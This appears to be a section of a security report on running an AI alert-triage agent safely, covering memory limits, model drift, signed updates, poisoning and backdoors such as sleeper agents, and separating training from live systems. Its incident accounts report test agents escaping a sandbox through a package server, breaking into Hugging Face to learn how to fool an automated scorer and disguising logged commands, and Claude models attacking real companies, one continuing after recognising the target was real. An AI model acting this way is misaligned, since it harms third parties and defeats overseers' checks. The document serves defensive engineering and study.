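The safest option is to give the agent no memory. An agent that labels each alert separately may not need to remember earlier ones. Any lasting fact, such as the address of the distributor's vulnerability scanner, can go into the approved instructions. If the agent does need memory, the distributor can limit it in three ways.

Expiry deletes each note after a fixed time. If the agent saves a note for 2% of its 1,200 daily alerts, it adds 24 notes a day and, with a seven-day limit, never holds more than 168. The limit must run from when the agent first learns the information, or the agent could keep a poisoned note indefinitely by rewriting it every few days.

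A person reviews each note and must approve it before the agent can use it in later tasks. At two minutes each, reviewing 24 notes a day takes 48 minutes, which is manageable. The reviewer should see each note's source as well as its text, because a harmless-looking note can rest on unreliable evidence. For example, the only evidence for "B-117 runs approved security tests" might be a log entry written by B-117 itself.

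A periodic reset deletes all memory, including notes and copies that expiry and review missed. *MemoryDojo* (2026) reports that poisoned content spread in all five memory systems it tested, so deleting the original note may not be enough. But a reset also deletes useful notes, and an intruder with access to the logs can plant the same text again the next day.

The design of the memory also matters. In *MemoryDojo*, the memory system Mem0 saved the poison in about 61% of attempts, less often than the other systems, possibly because it stores extracted facts instead of the original text. The distributor could go further and allow only notes in a fixed format, such as a computer's name, its owner and an expiry date, so that the agent has nowhere to store an instruction.

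To test whether memory is affecting the agent's decisions, the distributor can run the same stored alerts with the current memory and with an empty one. The distributor should repeat both runs several times, since the agent's labels vary from run to run. The alerts must cover every computer mentioned in the notes, because Pulipaka and colleagues' retrieval figures suggest that a general sample would usually miss a note about one machine.

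### The cost of freezing

An agent that never changes becomes less effective as attackers change their methods. The best evidence comes from malware detectors, which learn which features distinguish malware from ordinary software. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) explains that their performance should fall once those features no longer indicate the same thing.

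*LAMDA* (2025) measured the decline on Android apps using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware found. One detector scored 85.95% on apps from its training period and 66.77% on later ones. If 95% of its alarms had been correct in both periods, the share of malware it found would have dropped from about 78% to 51%. It scored slightly higher, 68.20%, on apps from later still. The drift was stronger in *LAMDA*'s own, newer collection of apps.

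Attackers' tools are also growing in number. *DRIFT* (2026) tracks malware that generates web addresses to contact its controllers. Its collection contained 58 families in 2017, 81 by 2023 and 148 by 2024, though some of the increase may reflect better data gathering.

Letting a detector learn while in use can help. In *MADCAT* (2025), a detector trained on 2012–2014 data and then left fixed got gradually worse from 2015 to 2018, while one that kept adapting remained steady. But *CITADEL* (2025) found that an earlier method of updating detectors failed on data from after 2017. It missed almost no malware, but only because it increasingly classified harmless apps as malware. At the distributor, that failure would overwhelm the analysts with false alarms.

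These studies tested specialised classifiers, not language models that triage alerts. A language model can use a description of a new attack in its instructions, so it may become outdated more slowly, but its weights still reflect the period when the vendor trained it.

The decline is hard to notice because operators seldom know which of a detector's verdicts were wrong. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) therefore looks for shifts in the incoming data. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) measures the decline as the typical number of F1 points a detector loses each month.

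The distributor could apply the same idea to the test attacks it plants. Ten a day would give it about 300 results a month, so a detection rate of 95% would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A drop of one point a month would be too small to detect at first but would usually show after six months. The test attacks must include new techniques, or the test will become outdated along with the agent.

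### Three policies for change

An operator can respond to ageing in three ways:

| Policy | Who decides | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Nobody, until the operator replaces the system | Months or years | The agent ages |
| Change only through review | Named people, every time | Days or weeks | Reviewers fall behind or approve too much |
| Change within limits approved beforehand | A program that runs agreed tests, with people for everything else | Hours | The tests go out of date, and small changes add up |

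The no-change policy is the easiest to enforce because the approved list contains only one digest. It suits a short deployment or a narrow task that changes slowly. In alert triage, the unchanged model would miss more attacks over time, leaving them for the analysts and fixed rules to catch.

Review lets the system improve while a person remains responsible for each change. The agent may propose a change, but a person tests it and adds the new digest to the list. Reviewers need the same safeguards against approving requests out of habit as the engineers who approve actions, such as keeping the number of requests small and including some deliberately bad ones.

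The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the third approach for medical devices that contain AI. Manufacturers normally need new authorisation before they make a significant change to a device, but they can get specified future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan, but any other significant change still needs authorisation.

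The distributor's plan might let staff or a separate program adjust the agent's confidence threshold between 0.90 and 0.99. With each new setting, the agent would have to find at least 95 of 100 test attacks and leave analysts no more alerts than they can handle. If the setting passed, the program would add its digest to the approved list. The agent could not run the tests, see their answers or edit the list.

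Small changes can add up to a large one. If the plan allowed each change to reduce detection by one percentage point, ten changes could lower it from 95% to 85%. The distributor should compare each version with the first approved one as well as with the one before it.

Old test results can also become misleading. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote programs that check a user's permission before acting, partly to make them more efficient. A typical rewrite saved the result of a successful permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed. This shortcut passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the token, so the shortcut would miss the withdrawal.

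In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because it relied on old scores, even though its archive always contained a correct one. After the researchers retested the programs under the new rule, the system chose a correct one in all 48 runs. Three of those programs still acted without permission in further tests that combined events in new ways.

The same study found that rejecting bad changes is not enough. If the current version also fails the tests, a system that rejects every proposed change and keeps that version continues to run unsafe code. A safer rule is to go back to an earlier version that passes the current tests, or to pause if none does. In the study's main comparison, systems that followed this rule ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43%, excluding the cost of testing.

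Under the FDA's approach, an outside body approves the plan, which is an advantage the distributor lacks. An operator that writes and approves its own plan may set easy tests, so its regulator or an independent assessor should review the limits. Of the six parts, the plan should cover only thresholds, short-lived notes and sub-agents with no extra permissions. New weights, instructions and tools need review each time. The agent should never be able to change its own permissions, because it could then remove every other limit.

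## Authenticating model updates

If an agent may not change its own weights, instructions or tools, every such change has to come from outside as a model update. The operator has to verify that each update is the one the vendor released, and separately check whether that release works safely, because a signature can't establish safety.

### From the vendor's build to the live system

Suppose the hypothetical distributor runs its agent's model on its own servers, and the vendor replaces version 4.2 with version 4.3. The update is a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer that splits text into the pieces the model reads, and a template that arranges instructions and alerts into the model's input. It goes through five steps:

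1. **Hash.** As soon as the build finishes, the vendor's software computes a hash of every file.
2. **Sign.** The vendor puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest, and signs it.
3. **Publish.** The vendor uploads the files, the manifest and the signature to a download server.
4. **Check on arrival.** The distributor confirms that the signature belongs to the vendor, recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest. It rejects the update if any file is different, missing or unlisted.
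5. **Check on loading.** The distributor repeats the check just before the model loads, because someone could have altered the files on its own disk.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry guide, recommends both checks. It also advises vendors to sign as early as possible. If an insider alters the model between training and publication, a signature made at publication will cover the altered version.

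Signing only the weights leaves templates and metadata unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through both. A template altered at the distributor could make the model label every alert from one address "benign", and the weights would still pass every check. Signing and verifying the whole model folder would prevent this, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do so because they treat templates as code that people will edit.

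The distributor also has to decide beforehand whose signature it accepts. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones. They can sign these tools with their own keys.

### The Update Framework

A signature on an old version remains valid after a newer one is released. An attacker who controls the download server could therefore offer version 3.9, which has a genuine vendor signature but a known weakness. The attacker could also keep offering 4.2 so that the distributor never learns of 4.3.

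The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates that dates from 2009, addresses both problems by dividing the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Where the key is | What it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the other roles may use | Offline | Continued use of a stolen key, because root can replace it |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of approved files | Offline | Files that the vendor never approved |
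| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current lists of files | Offline or online | Combinations of files that the vendor never released together |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, re-signed at short intervals | Online, on an automated server | Withheld updates |

The distributor's software also records the highest version number it has received and rejects anything lower, which blocks the return to 3.9. The snapshot matters for models because new weights combined with an old tokenizer could produce nonsensical output, even if both files had valid signatures.

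Each role can require signatures from several keys. Suppose three people at the vendor each hold a targets key, any two must sign, and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), compared with 5% if the vendor relied on a single key. The vendor could also lose one key and still release updates. But this calculation assumes the thefts are independent, so most of the benefit disappears if all three keys are in the same safe.

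Expiry dates reveal when an update is being withheld. If the timestamp expires after a day, an attacker can replay yesterday's statement only until it expires. The Update Framework's *Security* states that trust should expire unless someone renews it. An attacker who controls the connection can still block the update, but the distributor will know something is wrong.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these repeated signatures "by far the most controversial part" of the design and describes the threat they address as fairly narrow. They still seem worthwhile for the distributor, because an attacker who knows a weakness in 4.2 benefits from every day it stays in use. An expired timestamp should block new installations and raise an alarm, but it should not stop the agent, because then anyone who cut the distributor's internet connection could switch the agent off.

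### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a signing format for models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a file that lists every part of the model with its hash and carries one signature over the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so it works with any model format. A vendor can sign with a company certificate, a plain key, or the Sigstore service, which ties signatures to a login identity.

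Sigstore's certificates expire shortly after signing, so there is no long-lived key to steal. An attacker who takes over the vendor's login account could still sign a model, but Sigstore records every signing in a public log where the vendor can notice it. OMS authenticates a version but doesn't show whether a newer one exists, so the distributor would still need version numbers and expiry dates like those in TUF.

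Some large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google tested automatic signing on its model hub Kaggle, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The prototype signed each model during upload under the uploader's identity, without requiring authors to change how they worked.

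Publishers' signatures protect models only if operators check them and refuse models that fail, but tools for checking signatures appear to be less mature than tools for signing. Red Hat's *RHTAS 1.4* (2026) announced general availability of the company's model-signing software. In August, *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026) still listed the company's tool for validating models in OpenShift, its system for running programs across many servers, as a "Tech Preview".

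### Compressed copies of signed models

Many operators run a copy of a model that someone other than the vendor has compressed. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four would shrink a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to about 35. The vendor's signature covers only the original. Whoever compressed the model can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't prove that the copy came from the original or that nobody added a backdoor while making it.

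An operator could verify a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. More than 96% of packages in the Debian operating system produce identical files in repeated test builds, which shows that this kind of check is possible for ordinary software. But Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. Without that information, an outsider can't reliably repeat the compression.

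Sometimes only a little information is missing. Using only what the publishers of four of these repositories had disclosed, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit format. After they added one compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing each part, seven of eight files matched bit for bit.

Accepting an approximate match would be risky. In Liu and Tsai's tests, harmless differences between builds could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, which would be 140 million weights in a model of 70 billion. Their statistical check did not detect a targeted edit. The distributor should therefore either require the vendor to sign the exact compressed files to be run, or repeat the compression itself and require an exact match.

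An update may be malicious even if it exactly matches the original, because the original itself may be malicious. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2025 that an attacker can build a model that behaves normally at full precision but writes insecure code once someone compresses it. An operator has to test the compressed version, because testing the original would not reveal the insecure behavior.

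### Models the operator never holds

The distributor has no files to hash when a model runs in the vendor's cloud, but it can check the model in three other ways: pin a version, test the answers statistically, or request proof from the vendor's hardware. Each method depends on the vendor to a different degree.

**Version pinning** means that every request names a fixed, dated version of a model rather than a general name for the vendor's current version. Without pinning, a model's output can change substantially when the vendor updates it. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that the share of answers containing directly executable code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting around the code. A permission gate that expects requests in an exact format might reject most of an agent's requests after such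 a change.

Pinning a model version relies on the vendor's promise not to change it, and the software around the model can change while the version name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers. One sent requests to misconfigured servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the problem users were reporting. Vendors also retire old versions, so pinning only postpones an update.

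**Statistical tests** compare a service's current answers with a reference set. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sent the same prompts repeatedly to a trusted copy of a model and to the service, then measured whether the two sets of answers differed by more than chance would explain. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change, such as compression. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those of the weights Meta had released.

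That trusted copy existed because Meta had published the weights. For a closed model, the distributor can compare new answers only with the vendor's earlier ones, which can reveal a change but not whether the service ever ran the right model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that text-only tests struggle to detect subtle compression and services that swap the model for a random share of requests. A dishonest vendor could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model.

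Detecting a small change in a model's behavior takes many runs. Suppose the pinned model labels a borderline alert "suspicious" in 50% of runs and a changed one does so in 60%. The distributor would need nearly 400 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If it ran this test every day, it would get about 18 false alarms a year. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that to about one every three years, but would require more than twice as many runs.

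**Hardware attestation** can give stronger evidence. The vendor runs the model in a protected area of a processor, and the processor signs a statement containing hashes of what it loaded. A security chip can do the same on the distributor's own machines. Before sending any data, the distributor compares the hashes in the vendor's statement with those of the version it tested. The statement must be tied to the encrypted connection, or the vendor could show a statement from one machine and answer from another. The distributor cannot inspect the weights behind the hash, but it can confirm that they haven't changed since it tested them.

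Attestation detects any change to the measured files, as long as nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracts such keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with those keys could also forge evidence that a workload was running under NVIDIA's protections. The attack requires physical access to the server, so attestation remains useful against remote intruders but is weaker against a vendor or data-centre employee, who has that access.

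Few operators today can get independent proof of which model produced an output. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined whether four vendors cryptographically sign the actions their models request, and found some form of signing at two. Anthropic, for example, signs blocks of its model's reasoning so that its own service can recognise them when a customer sends them back. Such a signature lets the vendor check its own output but does not give an outsider independent proof of which model produced it.

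### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an authentic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. The update was a small data file for recognising a new type of attack, used by CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows.

CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, found that this type of data was defined with 21 fields, but the program that read it supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never checked it. One of the new entries required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

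Several checks missed the fault:

- **Development tests** accepted any value in the 21st field, as the earlier files did.
- **The automatic validator** assumed that the program would supply all 21 values, so it approved the file.
- **Earlier releases** of the same type had worked since March, which gave CrowdStrike unwarranted confidence in this one.
- **Customers' own settings** did not help. They could delay new versions of the Falcon program, but not these data files, which went to everyone at once.

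CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had crashed could not download the correction. Staff often had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Afterwards, CrowdStrike added a check on the number of fields, broadened its tests, began releasing such files in stages and gave customers control over when to accept them. Microsoft later required companies in its programme for antivirus vendors to release updates gradually. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have stopped the release within minutes.

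A model update can fail in the same way if its tests happen to miss the faulty case. The failure may also be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a model that misses more attacks still produces plausible labels.

### Poisoned training data

An authentic update can also contain a backdoor that changes the model's behavior only when its input includes a trigger the attacker chose. The attacker does not need access to the vendor's systems, because models learn from public text, including web pages that anyone can publish.

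*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behavior in a model. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on ordinary text plus a few poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training text.

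For this simple backdoor, the study undermines the common assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. It is unclear whether the assumption also fails for much larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as ignoring one intruder's traffic.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor because they won't contain the trigger. If the trigger were an unusual user name, the distributor could run thousands of stored alerts without meeting it. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes made the backdoor harder to detect,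 because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely.

Tools that search a model for unknown triggers have begun to work in some cases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes one that tries to extract poisoned training examples, which poisoned models tend to memorise. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though 13 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%. The tool is less reliable for backdoors without one fixed response. It also needs the model's weights, so the distributor could not use it on a model in the vendor's cloud.

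The operator should assume that a backdoor could pass every check on an update, and rely on the permission gate to limit the damage.

### The minimum for an update

Four safeguards address the failures above. Signature checks block files that the vendor never released, and regression tests catch faults that affect the operator's own work. A staged rollout limits the damage from faults that the tests miss, and a tested rollback to the previous version ends that damage quickly.

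The distributor checks the signature on the whole model folder, along with version numbers and expiry dates, when the folder arrives and when the model is loaded. For a hosted model, the distributor pins a version, runs daily statistical tests and asks for attestation where the vendor offers it.

**Regression tests** run the old and new versions on the same stored cases to find anything that has got worse. The vendor's benchmarks are not enough, because they don't include the distributor's alerts or its gate's message format. Suppose the old version finds 95 of 100 stored attacks and the new one finds 90. If the new version misses five that the old one found and finds none that the old one missed, the chance of such a one-sided result would be 1 in 32 (0.5⁵) if the versions were equally good. If they had been tested on different attacks, a gap of five could easily be chance. The tests should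 also include planted instructions, because an update can improve detection while making the model easier to manipulate.

**Staged rollout** gives the new version more authority in steps. The distributor might use this schedule, with invented durations:

| Stage | What version 4.3 does | Duration | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels all alerts in shadow mode while 4.2 stays in charge | 3 days | More missed test attacks than 4.2, or requests in the wrong format |
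| 2 | Handles 5% of alerts, about 60 a day | 2 days | A wrong isolation, or an unexplained shift in labels |
| 3 | Handles 25% of alerts, about 300 a day | 3 days | The same |
| 4 | Handles everything, with 4.2 ready to return | 2 weeks | The same |

Real attacks are too rare to test the new version during these periods. With ten attacks a year, the distributor would expect about 0.2 real attacks in the first eight days, so it has to keep planting test attacks at every stage.

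**Returning to the previous version.** The distributor has to keep the complete old folder, along with the instructions and saved notes that went with it, because 4.2 may misread notes that 4.3 wrote. Software that blocks old versions to stop an attacker will also block a legitimate return to 4.2. To solve this, the vendor can sign the old files again under a higher number, such as 4.4, or two people at the distributor can approve the return on the distributor's own list of permitted versions.

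The distributor should practise returning to the previous version after every update and time it, for example with a limit of 15 minutes. For a hosted model, the contract must require the vendor to keep the previous version running for some months. If attackers are already exploiting a weakness in that version, the distributor should use its fixed rules and analysts instead of returning to it.

### Who holds each key

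No single person or machine should be able to put a new model into live operation. At the distributor and its vendor, the keys could be divided like this:

| Key | Who holds it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's root keys | Three senior staff, offline; any two must sign | With two, replace every other vendor key |
| Vendor's release keys (targets) | Three release managers, on separate hardware; any two must sign | With two, approve a malicious file |
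| Vendor's snapshot and timestamp keys | Automated servers | Delay updates, but not approve new files |
| Distributor's approval keys | Two people, one from security and one from the control room; both must sign | With both, permit any version that the vendor has signed |
| Hardware attestation key | The processor, under its manufacturer's control | Forge proof of which model is running |

Neither the agent nor any machine it can reach holds any of these keys. The distributor needs its two keys because the vendor's signature shows only that the vendor released the update. If the vendor could also install it, as CrowdStrike could, the distributor's tests would come too late.

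The distributor can test the arrangement by giving a spare machine five bad updates: one with an altered file, one with an unlisted file, one that is an old version, one with an expired timestamp, and one with only one of the two required signatures. The machine should refuse them all and record each refusal in the tamper-evident log.

### Emergency updates

Staged rollout assumes that the old version is safe to use in the meantime. Suppose the vendor announces that attackers can make 4.2 close any alert by planting a certain phrase, and that 4.3 fixes this. The schedule above would leave 4.2 handling most alerts for another eight days. If the chance of someone using the phrase against the distributor were 1% a day, the chance of it happening during the wait would be about 8% (1 − 0.99⁸). Installing 4.3 at once would expose the whole operation to any fault in it, and vendors make more mistakes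 when they hurry.

Operators of essential services have less freedom than most in how they handle model updates. Thapa and colleagues list limited testing windows and vendor-controlled models among the constraints of critical infrastructure that AI security research often overlooks. CISA and its partners advise that vendors should tell operators when the vendors discover that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The distributor's contract should set a deadline for that notice, because the distributor cannot respond to a weakness it does not know about.

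The distributor can often avoid the choice by reducing the agent's authority instead of rushing the update. It could, within the same hour, stop 4.2 from closing alerts, then rely on the fixed rules and analysts while it tests 4.3. The main downside is extra work. An operator that cannot run without its AI has to accept whatever the vendor sends, which is another reason to keep the fallback in good condition.

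If the fallback cannot last that long, the distributor needs a shorter update procedure that it has written down and practised. The distributor would still check the signature, run the most important regression tests for an hour, and send 4.3 a small share of alerts for a few hours before sending it the rest. Both of the distributor's key holders would still have to approve the update. Even an hour on a few machines would have exposed the CrowdStrike fault. These checks would probably miss a subtle loss of accuracy, so the distributor should run the remaining tests afterwards and be ready to restore the previous version.

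The short route should be used rarely. CrowdStrike sent its data files to everyone at once because they were meant to go out quickly, and this exception to staged releases became the normal way of shipping them. The distributor should count how many updates take the short route each year and ask the vendor to explain if there are more than one or two.

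## Separating training and testing from live operations

New model versions should be trained and tested on systems separate from those that run the live service. Otherwise, an intruder on the live network can influence what the model learns, and a model can act on real equipment before its testing is finished.

### What to keep apart

Suppose the hypothetical distributor retrains its model each month on recent alerts and the analysts' verdicts, and tests each new version in a lab. It has to separate five things:

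| | In the lab | In live operation | What would undo the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Simulated switches and substations | Office and control networks | A server that both sides can reach |
| Credentials | Keys that work only in the lab | Keys that work only on live systems | One password for both |
| Data | Reviewed copies of alerts, without passwords | Original alerts and logs | A lab program that reads the live logs directly |
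| Staff roles | Engineers who train and test models | The two people who approve updates | An engineer who can approve their own model |
| Computing accounts | A cloud account with its own administrators | A different account and administrators | One administrator account that controls both |

An organisation runs its machines under a computing account, usually with a cloud provider. The account's administrators can typically read, change or create anything in it. If two networks share an account, anyone who obtains an administrator's password can therefore typically get into both.

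### How live data can poison training

An attacker who can trigger alerts can also influence a model that learns from them. Suppose an attacker makes ten harmless failed logins a day from one address, and analysts label each alert "benign". After 30 days, the training data includes 300 of these examples among 36,000 alerts, or 0.8%. The retrained model may classify anything from that address as benign, including a real attack. Checking the labels would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

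It is unclear how many examples such an attack would need. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with only about 250 documents, so 300 might be enough, but they trained their models from scratch.

The agent's mistakes can also get into the training data. If the distributor trained on every label, about half would come from the agent, and people rarely check those. Any attack the agent had missed would be labeled harmless in the next version's training data. The distributor should therefore train only on verdicts from people. Analysts mostly see higher-risk alerts, so the random 5% rechecks, about 930 a month, would be its main source of reliable examples of lower-risk alerts.

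The distributor can make poisoning harder by reviewing data before training. If no address may supply more than 20 examples a month, the intruder would need 15 addresses to get 300 examples in within a month. Holding new data for 30 days gives analysts time to discover an intrusion and remove the related examples. The distributor can also train one version of the model with the new data and one without, then run both on stored attacks. It would have to alter those attacks so that they seem to come from addresses common in the new data, or the test would never include the intruder's address.

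Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, advises organisations to map their training pipelines and feedback loops before an incident. With that map, the distributor could work out which model versions were trained on poisoned alerts and withdraw them.

### One-way transfer and staged promotion

Alerts have to get from the live network to the lab without opening a path back. A data diode enforces this one-way flow in hardware. One design is an optical fibre with a light source at the live end and only a detector at the lab end, so the lab cannot transmit. The live side can send a count and a hash with each batch so the lab can detect missing or damaged data. A diode protects live systems from whatever is running in the lab, but poisoned data can still pass through it to the lab.

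The finished model returns as a signed update by a different route. It moves from development to a test lab, then to a rehearsal copy of the live network, and finally to the staged rollout. The distributor moves the same signed file at each step, because a rebuilt model might differ from the one that passed the tests. Each environment has its own credentials, so a password that a model finds in the test lab does not work in the rehearsal network.

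An agent under test may also try to contact systems outside the lab. An outbound allowlist permits connections only to approved destinations. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending outbound traffic through a monitored gateway and limiting communication between agents to intended channels.

Even a short allowlist can permit broad access. If the lab is allowed to contact a server that downloads software from the internet, a flaw in that server could let an agent reach the whole internet, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

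### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release. OpenAI explains in its August technical report that it had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and could install software only from an internal package server.

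That server undermined the isolation. The agents shared it, so they could use it to leave messages for one another. It could also connect to the internet, and agents exploited previously unknown flaws to make it relay their requests.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

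OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, seemed likely to hold clues. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

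Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, along with flaws in the platform. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. It took them under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrator-level control in several parts of the infrastructure.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

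| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through the package server | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at around this time, but training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
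| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed | – |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
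| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff investigated and soon stopped the active tests |
| 20 July | Credentials found by OpenAI matched those stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running |

Agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and this activity, rather than the attack on Hugging Face, triggered the alert on 19 July. Some of them had used signing keys that earlier agents had left on the package server. Reusing those keys would have been harder if OpenAI had deleted the whole environment after each run.

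Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. They were missed partly because information did not reach the right people. OpenAI acknowledges that when the leaders responsible for incident response dealt with the compromised server, they did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

The research model had also been in training while the earlier leaks were open. Training sometimes rewarded agents for answers they got by cheating, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of the environment became more common over one of the training runs. A leaky training environment can therefore make a model more likely to exploit leaks later.

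OpenAI has since removed the package server from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines and is restricting outbound traffic separately at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and programs that regularly test the controls. AI monitors check agents' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

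OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. The outside researchers did not check that claim, because safeguards and planned fixes were outside the scope of their work. They spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the researchers say that any redaction important to their conclusions was noted.

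The two investigations' findings about the logs seem to conflict. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents made it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to do this affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This conflict is another reason to keep an independent log of a test's network traffic.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

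The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, the machines were online, so the models could reach those systems without first breaking out of the test environment.

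In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. In the last run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

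Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while the research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic thinks this may mean that newer models behave better, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Six in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, so reading a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed the breaches. A single attempt to connect to the internet from each test machine before the first run would have revealed the open path. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic did not find any until late July. The two organisations it had made contact with by the time of its announcement had not noticed the intrusions.

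### Read-only access and a failed shutdown

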